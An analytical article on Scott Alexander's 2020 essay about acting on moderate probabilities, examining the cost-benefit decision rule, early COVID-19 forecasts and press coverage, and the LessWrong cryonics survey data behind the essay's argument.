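# "A Failure, But Not of Prediction": Scott Alexander's essay on acting under moderate probabilities

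## What the essay argues

*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* is an essay about the slow response to COVID-19. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, published it on 14 April 2020 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The blog was a main meeting place of the rationalist community, a largely online movement whose members try to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs. Alexander argues that the pandemic was hard to foresee in February 2020, but that experts and journalists still failed because they treated an unproven danger as one that could be ignored.

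An article by Peter Kafka in Recode, the technology section of the news site Vox, prompted the essay. Kafka asked what went wrong with the media's coronavirus coverage and concluded that the media should get better at telling readers what it does not know. Alexander agrees up to a point. But a reporter who writes only that nobody knows how an outbreak will develop has given readers no idea what to do about it, and most of the essay concerns this problem.

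### The argument in steps

Alexander begins by defending the forecasters. Nate Silver, the election analyst, gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance just before Trump won in 2016. The superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment project picked for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave Brexit a 23 percent chance just before Britain voted for it. Alexander thinks both forecasts were close to the best anyone could have made with the available information. The coronavirus then surprised the same kind of people, including the superforecasters, who in February gave only a 3 percent chance of a very large outbreak within a month. Alexander also asks why, if the pandemic was so easy to predict, he had not predicted it on his own blog.

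Mitch Lindgren, one of the first commenters, objected that this made Silver's 29 percent sound like an error. Alexander replied that the two of them agreed, since even the best possible forecaster will often give less than even odds to things that then happen. In his view, the mistake came later, when most people turned "29 percent" into "Trump probably won't win" and stopped considering that he might. The essay is about this rounding down of moderate probabilities, such as 10 or 20 percent (its own examples), which are well below even but too large to dismiss when the stakes are high.

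Alexander then argues that a belief does not settle what to do. His evidence is an old survey about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The group with many paying customers gave the procedure slightly worse odds than the group with no interest in it. The groups differed in how they acted on similar numbers.

Alexander illustrates the two ways of acting with Goofus and Gallant, the badly behaved and well-behaved boys of a long-running comic strip in the American magazine *Highlights for Children*. He put his own captions on a strip from October 1980. The economist Steven Landsburg describes the pair in "Goofus, Gallant and the Law", a post on his blog, *The Big Questions*. Goofus treats a new idea as false until there is incontrovertible evidence for it. Gallant estimates how likely the idea is to be true, then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of acting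 on it.

In *On science, uncertainty, the atomic bomb, and covid-19*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2020) associates Goofus with the tradition of Karl Popper's falsificationism and statistical hypothesis testing. Scientists in that tradition hold to a hypothesis until the evidence against it is overwhelming, which protects them from seeing patterns that are not there. Häggström thinks Goofus deserves respect for this, but objects that the method is slow and rarely gives the probabilities that a person with an urgent decision needs. He later carries the comparison over to AI. Alexander similarly concedes that doctors' insistence on randomized trials is defensible in ordinary times.

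Goofus's mistake is that, while he waits, he acts as if the answer were no instead of suspending judgment. Alexander recalls people saying there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases, and compares this to taking comfort that an approaching asteroid is still several weeks away.

Alexander accepts the journalists' main excuse, that they were relaying what the experts told them, and he does not want reporters to try to out-argue epidemiologists. He would ask reporters only how confident, in percent, the experts were. A reporter need not print the figure but should have been working from one. If the figure was 10 percent, the headline should have been that there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and wreck the economy.

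The software developer Chris Krycho (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a newsletter issue he wrote the same week, illustrates the point with nutrition research. A report that science has proved trans fats healthy is plainly bad. A report that they "might" be healthy, with a note on the study's limits, is better, but most readers will take it to mean that "nobody knows anything about nutrition". Krycho wants reporters to ask the researchers and their critics how likely the finding is to be right and how widely it applies, so that readers can combine the answers with what they know about their own case.

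Alexander's Gallant would have checked prediction markets, asked leading experts for probabilities, heard numbers like 10 or 20 percent, and concluded that quarantine and social distancing were worthwhile. Alexander closes by praising people who did something like this, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who urged preparation without claiming to know that disaster was coming. He writes, "Uncertainty about the world doesn't imply uncertainty about the best course of action." He goes further and says that for someone good enough at handling uncertainty, accurate prediction becomes "almost superfluous". This strong claim needs some arithmetic that he leaves out.

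### The decision rule

The cost-benefit test that Gallant runs is short. Let P be the chance of the disaster, L the loss if it comes, C the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the loss that the precaution would avert. Without the precaution the expected loss, which is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, is P × L. With the precaution, C is certain and the expected loss falls to P × (1 − e) × L. The precaution is worth taking when the saving exceeds the cost:

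P × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, C / (e × L). The precaution is worth taking only when the probability is higher than that. The formula has no 50 percent threshold, so "probably won't happen" is a poor reason for doing nothing.

Weather forecasters have long used the same reasoning. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, gives the rule for a precaution that prevents the whole loss, which is to act whenever the probability exceeds C/L. This ratio varies from user to user, so the same forecast can justify acting for one person and waiting for another. For extreme events, the ratio is often low enough that a small probability justifies preparation. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers precautions that only reduce the loss. There the threshold is C / (L + C − M), where M is the person's total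 loss if the disaster comes after the precaution, including the cost of the precaution. Since M equals C + (1 − e) × L, the denominator simplifies to e × L, and the threshold is the break-even probability above.

The idea is also well known in American negligence law. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand noted that the probability rises when a storm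 threatens or the harbor is crowded. He also considered the burden of keeping an attendant aboard, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

*The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) adds a term that Hand's formula lacks, for precautions that only partly work. In its example, an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The victim can halve the risk for $40, which is worth doing because it reduces the expected loss by $50. The other party could remove the risk entirely for $60, which would be worth doing if nobody else had acted. But once the victim has spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the $60 precaution is no longer worth taking. Similarly, the value of closing schools in an epidemic depends on what a government has already closed.

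This example uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the essay. Set the loss from a pandemic at 100. A strict measure, such as a lockdown, costs 4 and averts half the loss, so it breaks even at a pandemic probability of 4 / (0.5 × 100), or 8 percent. A cheap step, such as stocking up on supplies, costs 0.2 and averts a tenth of the loss, so it breaks even at 2 percent.

| Chance of disaster | Expected saving from the strict measure (cost 4) | Expected saving from the cheap step (cost 0.2) |
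|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.5, not worth it | 0.3, worth it |
| 10 percent | 5, worth it | 1, worth it |
| 20 percent | 10, worth it | 2, worth it |

The cheap step passes in every row, so Alexander is right that an exact forecast hardly matters for that kind of precaution. The strict measure passes at the 10 and 20 percent of his examples but fails at 3 percent, where it would cost society 4 to prevent an expected loss of 1.5. The size of the probability therefore still matters, especially for the strict measures that were in dispute. Forecasting is unnecessary only when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. Krycho's version of the argument is easier to defend because he recommends basic preparation that "won't cost us much" if the danger passes, whereas Alexander's Gallant goes straight to quarantine and social distancing.

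The essay's key sentence is also ambiguous. Experts tell Gallant that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 or 20 percent, but Alexander then writes that "a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe" would justify tough measures. The two chances are equal only if the measures always work, because the chance of averting a catastrophe is the chance that it is coming multiplied by the chance that the measures stop it. If they work half the time, a 10 percent chance of averting catastrophe requires a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Landsburg repeats the sentence in his post without remarking on this.

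The slip makes tough measures look safer than they are. In the example above, a measure with a 10 percent chance of averting the whole loss is worth 10, against a cost of 4. If the disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and the measure would avert only half the loss, it is worth 5. If it would avert only a quarter, the disaster would need a 16 percent probability for the measure to break even, so at 10 percent it would not be worth its cost. Alexander's conclusion may well still hold, but it then depends on how well quarantine works, which he does not estimate.

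### Reception and the problem of false alarms

The essay drew 863 comments, and some readers doubted that anyone could hold a forecaster to a probability. Capt. Adama argued that Silver's forecasts of single elections were unfalsifiable as long as he never said 0 or 100 percent. Another commenter, GKChestertron, answered that a series of forecasts can still count for or against a forecaster. As GKChestertron recalled the odds, Silver had given the actual winners of three presidential elections a joint probability of about 25 percent, while anyone who gave Trump 1 percent in 2016 could not have given the same three results more than 1 percent. This is a good answer for elections, but pandemics are too rare for forecasters to build up such a record quickly.

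A commenter called zipok raised what seems a harder problem, recalling that in February any probability would have been little better than a guess and the only realistic option was to wait and see. The decision rule partly answers this, because a person only needs to know whether the probability is above the break-even point. That may be obvious for a precaution with little downside. For a more burdensome one, a vague estimate can include values on both sides of the break-even point, and then zipok's problem remains.

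Landsburg's post appeared the day after the essay. He wrote that he had nothing to add to Alexander's argument, but that it reminded him that legal systems can push people toward either way of thinking. He based this on a talk he had heard many years earlier by Shlomo Sternberg, a Harvard mathematician and scholar of Jewish law, and warned that he could not vouch for his memory of it. As he remembered it, Sternberg argued that Jewish law encourages people to minimize the probability of a bad outcome, while English and American law encourages them to minimize expected loss, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be.

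In one example, a person has three pieces of meat, two of them kosher, and loses track of which is which. Each piece is more likely kosher than not, so the person may eat each one, but after eating all three has certainly eaten the non-kosher piece. Alexander's Goofus can make the same mistake. If he ignores ten unrelated dangers because each has only a 10 percent chance of occurring, he still has about a 65 percent chance of facing at least one of them.

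As an example of Gallant's approach, Landsburg cited the jurist Richard Posner, who holds that the common law consistently rewards attention to expected values. When a ship's crew or passengers throw cargo overboard to save the vessel, all the cargo owners share the loss in proportion to the value of what they had aboard. A merchant who owns 20 percent of the cargo therefore bears 20 percent of the cost of jettisoning someone's piano and gets 20 percent of the benefit, so he has reason to throw it over only when the total benefit exceeds the total cost. But the common law does not always follow Gallant's approach. Roger Schlafly, one of Landsburg's readers, pointed out that civil courts decide facts on the preponderance of the evidence, so a judge can find something 51 percent likely and later proceedings will treat it as certain.

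Ignoring ten dangers is risky, but responding to all ten takes time and resources. Henri Hein, commenting under Landsburg's post, admitted he had been a Goofus about the coronavirus. His reason was that doomsayers are almost always wrong, and he cited predictions of a coming ice age, forests killed by acid rain, and the collapse of computers in 2000. Anyone who followed every alarmist's advice, stockpiling a year's supplies and building everything to withstand the worst earthquakes, would have no time or resources left for anything else.

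Two readers answered him. Harold argued that some of these alarms, such as acid rain and the computer bug, look false only because people acted on them, though Hein thought most of the computer effort had been unnecessary. The reader arch1 replied that dismissing every warning alike is a poor long-term strategy, and that people should weigh how likely each disaster is and how much harm it would do. This is the decision rule again, and it answers the objection if the objection is meant to cover every warning. Ten alarms at 10 percent each will on average include nine false ones. In the illustrative example, answering all ten with the strict measure costs 40 and saves 50 on average, so the policy is worthwhile despite the false alarms. At 3 percent each, it still costs 40 but saves only 15, so it is no longer worthwhile.

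Hein also had a better argument. He noted that the last comparable pandemic was a century earlier, so preparation on the scale that alarmists want would be overkill at least 99 percent of the time, and he doubted that it would pass a sober cost-benefit analysis. A precaution can be worthwhile even if it is unnecessary in most years, as fire insurance is. But if the chance of a pandemic in a given year is 1 percent, a standing precaution must cost less each year than a hundredth of the loss it would avert. Even the cheap step in the example would fail that test if someone had to pay for it every year.

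False alarms can also make people less responsive to later warnings, and a test that considers each alarm separately doesn't account for this. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add to the weather forecasters' model a compliance rate q, the chance that people act on a warning. The expected cost of issuing a warning is then q × C + (1 − q) × P × L. If q is constant, poor compliance reduces the benefit of a warning but doesn't change the break-even probability. But if each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning, it does extra harm that C doesn't include, and when warnings are issued at a 10 percent probability, nine in ten will be false alarms. A health agency therefore has some reason to wait for a probability above the break-even point before it issues a public warning, but this reason doesn't apply to a household quietly buying extra food.

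## The forecasts and press coverage of February 2020

Alexander's main evidence that the pandemic was hard to predict is that the best available predictors got it wrong. On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, and there were. The stock market reached an all-time high on 12 February and did not start to fall sharply until mid-March.

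### The 3 percent forecast

The superforecasters' question was narrow. Its public version, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January on Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The World Health Organization (WHO) had by then reported 2,798 confirmed cases. Forecasters chose among five ranges for the number the WHO would have reported by 20 March, from "Less than 10,000" to "More than 200,000". The highest range was correct, and the question closed on 19 March.

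The 3 percent came from Good Judgment's professional superforecasters, not from the 831 people who answered on the website. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for some of their pandemic forecasts, says they qualified by finishing in the top 1 or 2 percent of a series of government-funded tournaments, or later by ranking near the top on Good Judgment Open. The final crowd forecast of 100 percent listed on the website dates from the question's closing, when the WHO's count had already settled the answer.

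Two weeks after giving the 3 percent, the superforecasters saw no reason to revise it, according to *It's the ignorance, stupid* by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that works on communicating risk. The centre took this as a lesson in overconfidence. In early March the superforecasters put the chance of between 100,000 and 200,000 cases as high as 96 percent. By 13 March they had lowered that to 86 percent and raised the chance of more than 200,000 to 13 percent, according to *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group.

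Even 13 percent looks too low. The WHO's count on 12 March was 125,288, with about 7,000 new cases that day and 5,000 the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March at the current rate, and warned that wider testing could easily push it past 200,000. Daily new cases had just risen by about 40 percent in one day, and growth of only 6.5 percent a day would have taken the total past 200,000 by the deadline. A single day's jump can be noise, but the epidemic was growing exponentially. The superforecasters did fail at prediction on this question, though Alexander wants to clear them of that charge.

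The 3 percent forecast was about the number of cases reported by a certain date, so Alexander is wrong to treat it as the chance of a disastrous pandemic. If the WHO's total had passed 200,000 on 21 March instead of 19 March, the forecast would have looked good and the pandemic would have been just as deadly. The count also depended on testing. Greenberg (2020) pointed out on the website Clearer Thinking that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had tested only 426 people as of 25 February. He added that the daily number of new cases worldwide was not growing exponentially, but that this might only mean that laboratories had reached their limit.

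The forecasting questions also seem to have been written with a much smaller outbreak in mind. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February and asked about deaths by 1 June. The correct answer was "More than 5,500", a total the WHO's count had passed by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. Forecasters expecting 6,000 deaths would have chosen the same answer as those expecting 6 million.

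The stock market is weak evidence too. A share price averages over possible futures. If investors had seen a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cut prices by a third, they would have marked shares down by only about 3 percent, and ordinary good news can hide a fall of that size. Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, a skeptical history of how the rationalists' main forum reacted to the virus, reports that the S&P 500 lost about 7.5 percent between 14 and 25 February. Alexander thinks the drop that began on 20 February pointed to a mild inconvenience, but a 7.5 percent loss could equally reflect a modest chance of something much worse. Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* reports that the superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a recession from 18 percent in January to 36 percent in March.

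### Judging a forecast by one outcome

Alexander compares the coronavirus forecast to Nate Silver's forecast that Trump had a 29 percent chance of winning. He and Lindgren agreed that Trump's victory did not by itself make Silver's forecast wrong. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex, mitv150, compared it to saying a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six and then rolling a six. If Silver is well calibrated, about 29 of every 100 events he gives a 29 percent chance will happen, and Trump's victory can be one of them.

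Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster good. The commenter alawisgreen imagined someone who lists 60 near-certainties and 40 near-impossibilities and gives each a 60 percent chance, which would make them perfectly calibrated but useless. It also helps to compare forecasters on the same question, and Silver did well in 2016. Dan L recalled that betting markets gave Trump about a 10 percent chance the night before the election, so anyone who trusted Silver's number would have bet on Trump and made money. Eponymous recalled a rival forecaster who was so sure Clinton would win that he promised to eat a bug if Trump did. That forecaster had assumed that errors in different polls were independent, a mistake Silver pointed out before the vote.

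The commenter albatross11 suggested the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Silver's 29 percent forecast of a Trump victory scores (0.29 − 1)², or about 0.50. A forecast of 1 percent would have scored 0.98, and the superforecasters' 3 percent scores 0.94. About one in 33 of a well-calibrated forecaster's 3 percent events will happen, so a single miss doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But it counts against the superforecasters far more than Trump's victory counts against Silver. A forecast of 30 percent would have given ten times as much probability to what happened.

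### How likely a disaster looked

Some people were forecasting the disaster itself. Greenberg reported the estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, as they stood on 25 February:

| Outcome by the end of 2020 | Metaculus estimate |
|---|---|
| At least 6.3 million people infected | 50 percent |
| At least 60 million infected | 25 percent |
| At least 1 billion infected | 9 percent |
| At least 52,000 deaths | 50 percent |
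| At least 772,000 deaths | 25 percent |
| At least 100 million deaths | 3 percent |

Alexander's essay is about moderate probabilities like these, and Greenberg treated them much as Gallant would have. He wrote that Americans should worry less about the average outcome than about scenarios with a likelihood of 10 percent or lower. He then repeated the government's standard pandemic advice, such as storing two weeks of food and water, and noted that people who could easily do this might want to do it anyway.

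Infectious disease experts also made numerical forecasts. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys of epidemic modelers, beginning in mid-February. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. Each gave a range of possible values, and McAndrew and Reich averaged the resulting probability distributions with equal weights. In the first four surveys, the middle of the combined forecast was on average 51 percent below the number of US cases reported at the end of the week. The combined 90 percent ranges contained the true number all 13 times, though McAndrew and Reich concede that the ranges may have been too wide.

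The experts' biggest miss came in mid-March, when they predicted about 20,000 reported US cases by 29 March. The actual number was 122,653. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the error at a factor of about six. Hot Air (2020), a conservative news site, suggested that the experts might have misjudged the growth of testing more than the spread of the virus. The country was then only beginning to expand testing from 10,000 or 15,000 tests a day.

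In the same round, when fewer than 100 people in the country had died, the experts gave a 66 percent chance of more than 100,000 American deaths by the end of the year. The toll for 2020 was 336,802. The experts badly underestimated reported cases over the next two weeks but correctly judged that a disaster was more likely than not. This is strong evidence that an inaccurate forecast of cases is a poor guide to whether people could see the danger.

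The expert panel's forecast of deaths comes too late to show what the experts could foresee in February, because the organizers first asked about deaths on 16 March. One of the questions on 17 February was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April, according to McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. In Alexander's essay, Gallant asks top experts in February and hears "10 or 20 percent", but this panel, at least, had no such number at the time.

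Alexander wavers between treating 3 percent and at least 10 percent as the best estimate of the chance of disaster. He first presents the 3 percent as the work of one of the best predictive institutions in existence, but later asks journalists whether they are sure they want to go below 10 percent, given that Wuhan was already under total lockdown. Either estimate is a problem for his argument. If 3 percent was the best estimate, strict measures are hard to justify, since the lockdown in the earlier example broke even at 8 percent. If the best estimate was 10 percent or more, anyone who put the danger at 3 percent did fail at prediction.

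Alexander's best option is to stop using the 3 percent figure as evidence, because it was an answer to a different question. The Metaculus estimates fit his thesis much better, since they put the probability of a very deadly pandemic well below even odds but far too high to ignore. They date from 25 February, after Italy had begun to lock down towns, so the estimates for mid-February may have been lower. They still support a modest version of his claim, that a reader of public forecasts in late February could have seen that a catastrophe was a serious possibility, even though few people could have known that one was coming.

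Forecasting remained difficult after the pandemic began. In April 2020, Cambridge researchers asked 140 British experts for ranges they were 75 percent sure would contain the true figures for infections and deaths. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* reports that the experts' ranges contained the true figures only 44 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the public's. The experts' median forecast for British deaths in 2020 was 30,000, but the official toll was 75,346.

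### What experts told reporters

In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, Tetlock later called the experts "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger", though perhaps less good at adapting as the crisis developed. KFF Health News' *As Coronavirus Cases Rise In China* (2020), a digest of coverage for 3 February, already includes a New York Times report that many leading experts now thought a pandemic likely. Anthony Fauci, the head of the US infectious disease institute, said there would almost certainly be one, then added, "But will it be catastrophic? I don't know."

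Asking experts for their confidence as a percentage, as Alexander proposes, would have been most useful at this point. An expert who said "I don't know" could have meant 2 percent or 40 percent, and a household or a government would respond to those very differently.

Other experts were reassuring. In late January KFF Health News quoted William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine, who called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with that of flu. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Keeping perspective on the coronavirus outbreak* (2020) quoted the epidemiologist Michael Mina, who saw no evidence yet that the virus was more virulent than seasonal flu. BuzzFeed News ran a headline comparing the virus with flu and later replaced it because people were still sharing the story. The experts' statements support the journalists' excuse that they were relaying expert opinion,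 though given what Fauci and others were saying, journalists could also choose which experts to quote.

Most of the reassurance was true when it appeared, since flu was killing far more Americans at the time. On 31 January, the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman complained in *"No Reason for Alarm" Is a Foolishly Over-Reassuring Message* (Sandman, 2020) that officials kept stressing how small the risk was "here and now", when "worry is about the future". His diagnosis differs a little from Alexander's, because Goofus's mistake is to wait for proof, while Sandman's officials used the current risk to answer a question about future risk. PBS's *Why it's too early to compare COVID-19 with the flu* avoided the officials' mistake by explaining that a virus less threatening than flu now could become as deadly or worse.

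### Social pressure

Some readers thought the danger had been obvious. The commenter random_eddie wrote that "Predicting CV19 was not hard" and thought the hard part was resisting a reassuring story that officials and the media kept repeating and that status games reinforced. If so, Alexander can't infer much from the fact that he and his readers didn't publicly predict disaster. People may have stayed quiet because they didn't see it coming, or because they didn't want to look foolish.

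In his March 2020 post *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his own slow response to the virus. On 4 February a friend, whose parents both had the disease by the time of the post, asked him about the outbreak. He replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the outbreak was worth watching. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions of people might die, but he took a few more weeks to react accordingly. He suspected that his problem was more emotional than intellectual, and blamed his fear of being sneered at.

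Alexander's readers had similar stories. One suggested at a faculty lunch in mid-February that canceling a large physics conference was a good idea. Several people laughed, and the department chair accused the reader of "fear-mongering". Another reasoned in early March that everyone in the country would catch the virus and 1 percent would die, or about 3 million people. That sounded crazy, so the reader "chickened out" and publicly predicted 30,000. The second story is a problem for Alexander's remedy as well as his diagnosis, because a reporter who asked this reader for a number would have got one a hundred times lower than the reader's own estimate.

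Accounts of social pressure don't show that the danger was plain to everyone, since people who remember having been right are more likely to write in. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist David Karger also asked how many of the unconventional voices had been wrong, because some people will always be right by luck. Yarrow doubts that the rationalists were even early. The first prominent call to prepare on LessWrong, their forum, came on 28 February, three days after the CDC had told Americans to expect severe disruption. But posts on one forum are an incomplete record. Yarrow also quotes Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who harshly criticized the pandemic discussion among effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with the rationalists'. Lewis still thought that many of those he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve".

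### Tufekci, Piper and the same-number conjecture

Alexander suggests that the people who worried early didn't necessarily give the pandemic a higher probability than the experts did, but were better at acting on the same probability. He offers no data for this. The commenter albatross11 proposed collecting some by finding out how many doctors and epidemiologists had taken concrete steps to prepare, compared with other professionals. Another commenter, Quixote, who worked in risk management at a large bank, said that the whole department had stocked up on food by early February. They had also agreed on the number of local cases at which they would start working from home. This is a good example of acting under uncertainty, but Quixote didn't say what probability the department had in mind.

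Alexander's clearest example is Zeynep Tufekci. In 2014 she warned about Ebola in much the same terms she later used for COVID-19, and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000 cases, almost all in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because Tufekci said the outbreak might become a catastrophe and because warnings like hers may have helped contain it. The first reason is sound, but the second could excuse any false alarm, so it needs evidence that the warnings changed what governments did. One disaster in two warnings would be an excellent record by the decision rule, but Alexander picked these two cases afterward, so they can't establish how often Tufekci's warnings come true.

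He also says that she is no better than anyone else at telling which epidemics will be bad. But in *Lessons from a Pandemic Anniversary*, published a year later in her newsletter, The Insight, Tufekci explains how she concluded in January 2020 that a pandemic was likely. The Chinese government had locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and she reasoned that it would not do so unless the situation was grave. A paper by Chinese scientists then reported that some patients had mild or unusual symptoms, and China's health minister said that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. Tufekci had long taught her students that the world contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003 because patients reliably ran a fever and did not infect others before it appeared. The new virus lacked both features. She may remember her reasoning as neater than it was, but she was working from her tweets of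 the time. Her account suggests that she reached a higher probability through better inference, which counts against Alexander's conjecture in the case he thought clearest.

Kelsey Piper's coverage fits the conjecture better at first sight. She wrote on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play". She argued that there was too much uncertainty to tell people they had nothing to worry about, and soon followed up with a guide advising them to buy food and supplies. Alexander linked to the guide in *Coronavirus* (2020), a Slate Star Codex post of 2 March. The worst case she described was a death toll in the tens of thousands, which was far too low. The error made little difference to her advice about buying food, but it would have greatly affected a decision about closing a city.

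But Piper's article was milder than her private view. *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, by Zucker, recounts that Piper wrote on Twitter in late March 2020 that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine and had been more cautious in print. She hadn't wanted to sound alarmist or to get ahead of public health officials, who were still calling the risk low. Zucker attributes this to incentives, since a journalist who raises an alarm loses credibility at once, while the harm from a missed warning comes later and falls on everyone.

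This is a serious rival to the Goofus explanation. Journalists responding to incentives may stock up at home while reassuring their readers, which journalists who reason like Goofus should see no need to do. Piper, whom Alexander holds up as a model for the rest of the press, did something close to this. One case can't show how common this was, and some reporters surely believed what they wrote. But where incentives are the cause, teaching reporters to think in probabilities will not be enough. Zucker's preferred remedy is prediction markets, which pay people for accurate forecasts, however alarming. On 25 February, Metaculus, where no real money is at stake, was already showing a 25 percent chance of at least 772,000 deaths. A reporter could have found that number in a few minutes, but would still have needed courage to publish it.

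## The cryonics survey and face masks

Alexander's cryonics survey provides his only data on people who act differently on similar probabilities. He then uses the same idea to explain why health agencies advised the public not to wear face masks.

### Cryonics

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* describes the ideal cryonics procedure, which begins the moment the patient's heart stops. A team restarts the circulation while cooling the body to just above freezing, adds a medical antifreeze, and then stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 degrees Celsius.

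The Slate Star Codex essay describes a survey in which frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning gave cryonics a 12 percent chance of working, and many had paid for it in advance. A control group "with no interest in cryonics" gave it 15 percent. To explain these numbers, Alexander imagines the control group reasoning that 15 percent is less than half, so cryonics probably won't work and they shouldn't sign up. He imagines the frequent users deciding that a 12 percent chance of eternal life is worth the cost of a freezer.

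The forum was LessWrong, where Alexander had already made this argument in a 2014 post. The 12 and 15 percent come from the forum's 2012 survey. The "control group" was newcomers who had been on the forum for less than six months and had no karma, the points users earn for posts and comments. The frequent users had been there for more than two years and had over 1,000 points. In the 2013 survey, 93 newcomers gave cryonics an average chance of 21 percent, and none had signed up. The 134 experienced users gave it 15 percent, and 13 percent of them had signed up. Only 48 percent of the newcomers rejected the idea of signing up, so "no interest" describes them poorly.

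The survey question was also narrower than the essay suggests. *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, from the Brain Preservation Foundation, quotes the question, which asked for the chance that "an average person cryonically frozen today" would return to life, assuming that no global catastrophe destroyed civilization first. Someone who thought such a catastrophe likely would have given their own revival lower odds than their survey answer.

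Commenters on the 2014 post found a more serious problem. One of them used the public data to separate the experienced users who had signed up from those who had not. Those who had signed up gave an average estimate of about 26 percent, and those who had not gave about 12 percent. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, pointed out that the post had merged these two groups. The 18 experienced users who had signed up were fairly optimistic, but the 105 who had not were mostly pessimistic and pulled the average down. Experienced users as a whole therefore looked both more doubtful than the newcomers and more willing to sign up, although the doubters and those who had signed up were largely different people.

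Gwern, in *LessWrong and cryonics*, relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within the groups that make them up. Gwern pooled 3,920 responses from the surveys of 2009 to 2014, about 64 percent of which were complete enough to use. People who gave cryonics a higher probability of working were closer to signing up, as common sense would suggest, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between karma and signing up was only 0.06, though a few users with enormous karma scores make that figure hard to interpret.

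The reanalysis doesn't explain why so few newcomers had signed up. At the experienced users' rate, about 12 of the 93 would have been customers, and their higher average estimate gives no reason to expect fewer. But they had been on the forum for an average of only 1.3 months, which is little time to arrange cryonic preservation. They may also have been younger. In the 2014 survey, the average estimate was 27 percent among respondents under 26 and 18 percent among those over 26, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation, and young people have less money and less reason to hurry. Long-standing users had also spent years among people who favored cryonics. Any of these differences could produce the gap without the experienced users being better at handling probabilities. Gwern wrote code to test whether experience affects sign-up directly or only through the estimated probability, but reported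 no result.

Part of Alexander's claim survives all this. The median estimates from two of the surveys, grouped by people's attitude to signing up, show it better than the averages he used:

| Attitude to signing up | Experienced users, 2013 | All respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 21.5 percent | 17.5 percent |
| Want to, but have not | 25 percent | 30 percent |
| Still considering it | 5 percent | 10 percent |
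| Not interested | 1 percent | 5 percent |

Most people who signed up thought cryonics would probably fail. Three quarters of the experienced customers in 2013 gave it a chance of 33 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 7 percent or less. The investor Peter Thiel has the same attitude. Mollman (2023) reports in *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he's signed up to be cryogenically preserved* that Thiel is "not convinced it works". The people in the second row are better evidence for Alexander's argument than the newcomers. They were at least as optimistic as the customers and wanted to sign up but hadn't, although some lived where no provider operates.

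One commenter wrote that Alexander no longer endorses the 2014 post, without saying where he had withdrawn it. He hadn't given up its main idea by 2020, when he wrote that he had "learned something really important" from the survey. In the essay, he warns of "potential objections and complications" and links to further discussion, but doesn't mention that the customers were more optimistic than the other experienced users.

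The survey also can't show that people who declined were reasoning badly. Under the decision rule, the value of a 12 percent chance depends on how much a person wants the result, and people differ greatly in how much they want to wake up in a distant century. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) covered 1,487 people and found more interest among those who wanted a longer life or hoped to see the future. Someone who gives cryonics a 15 percent chance but has no wish for a second life is right not to pay for it. Alexander's Goofus would also decline, but for a bad reason, and the essay's survey doesn't distinguish between them.

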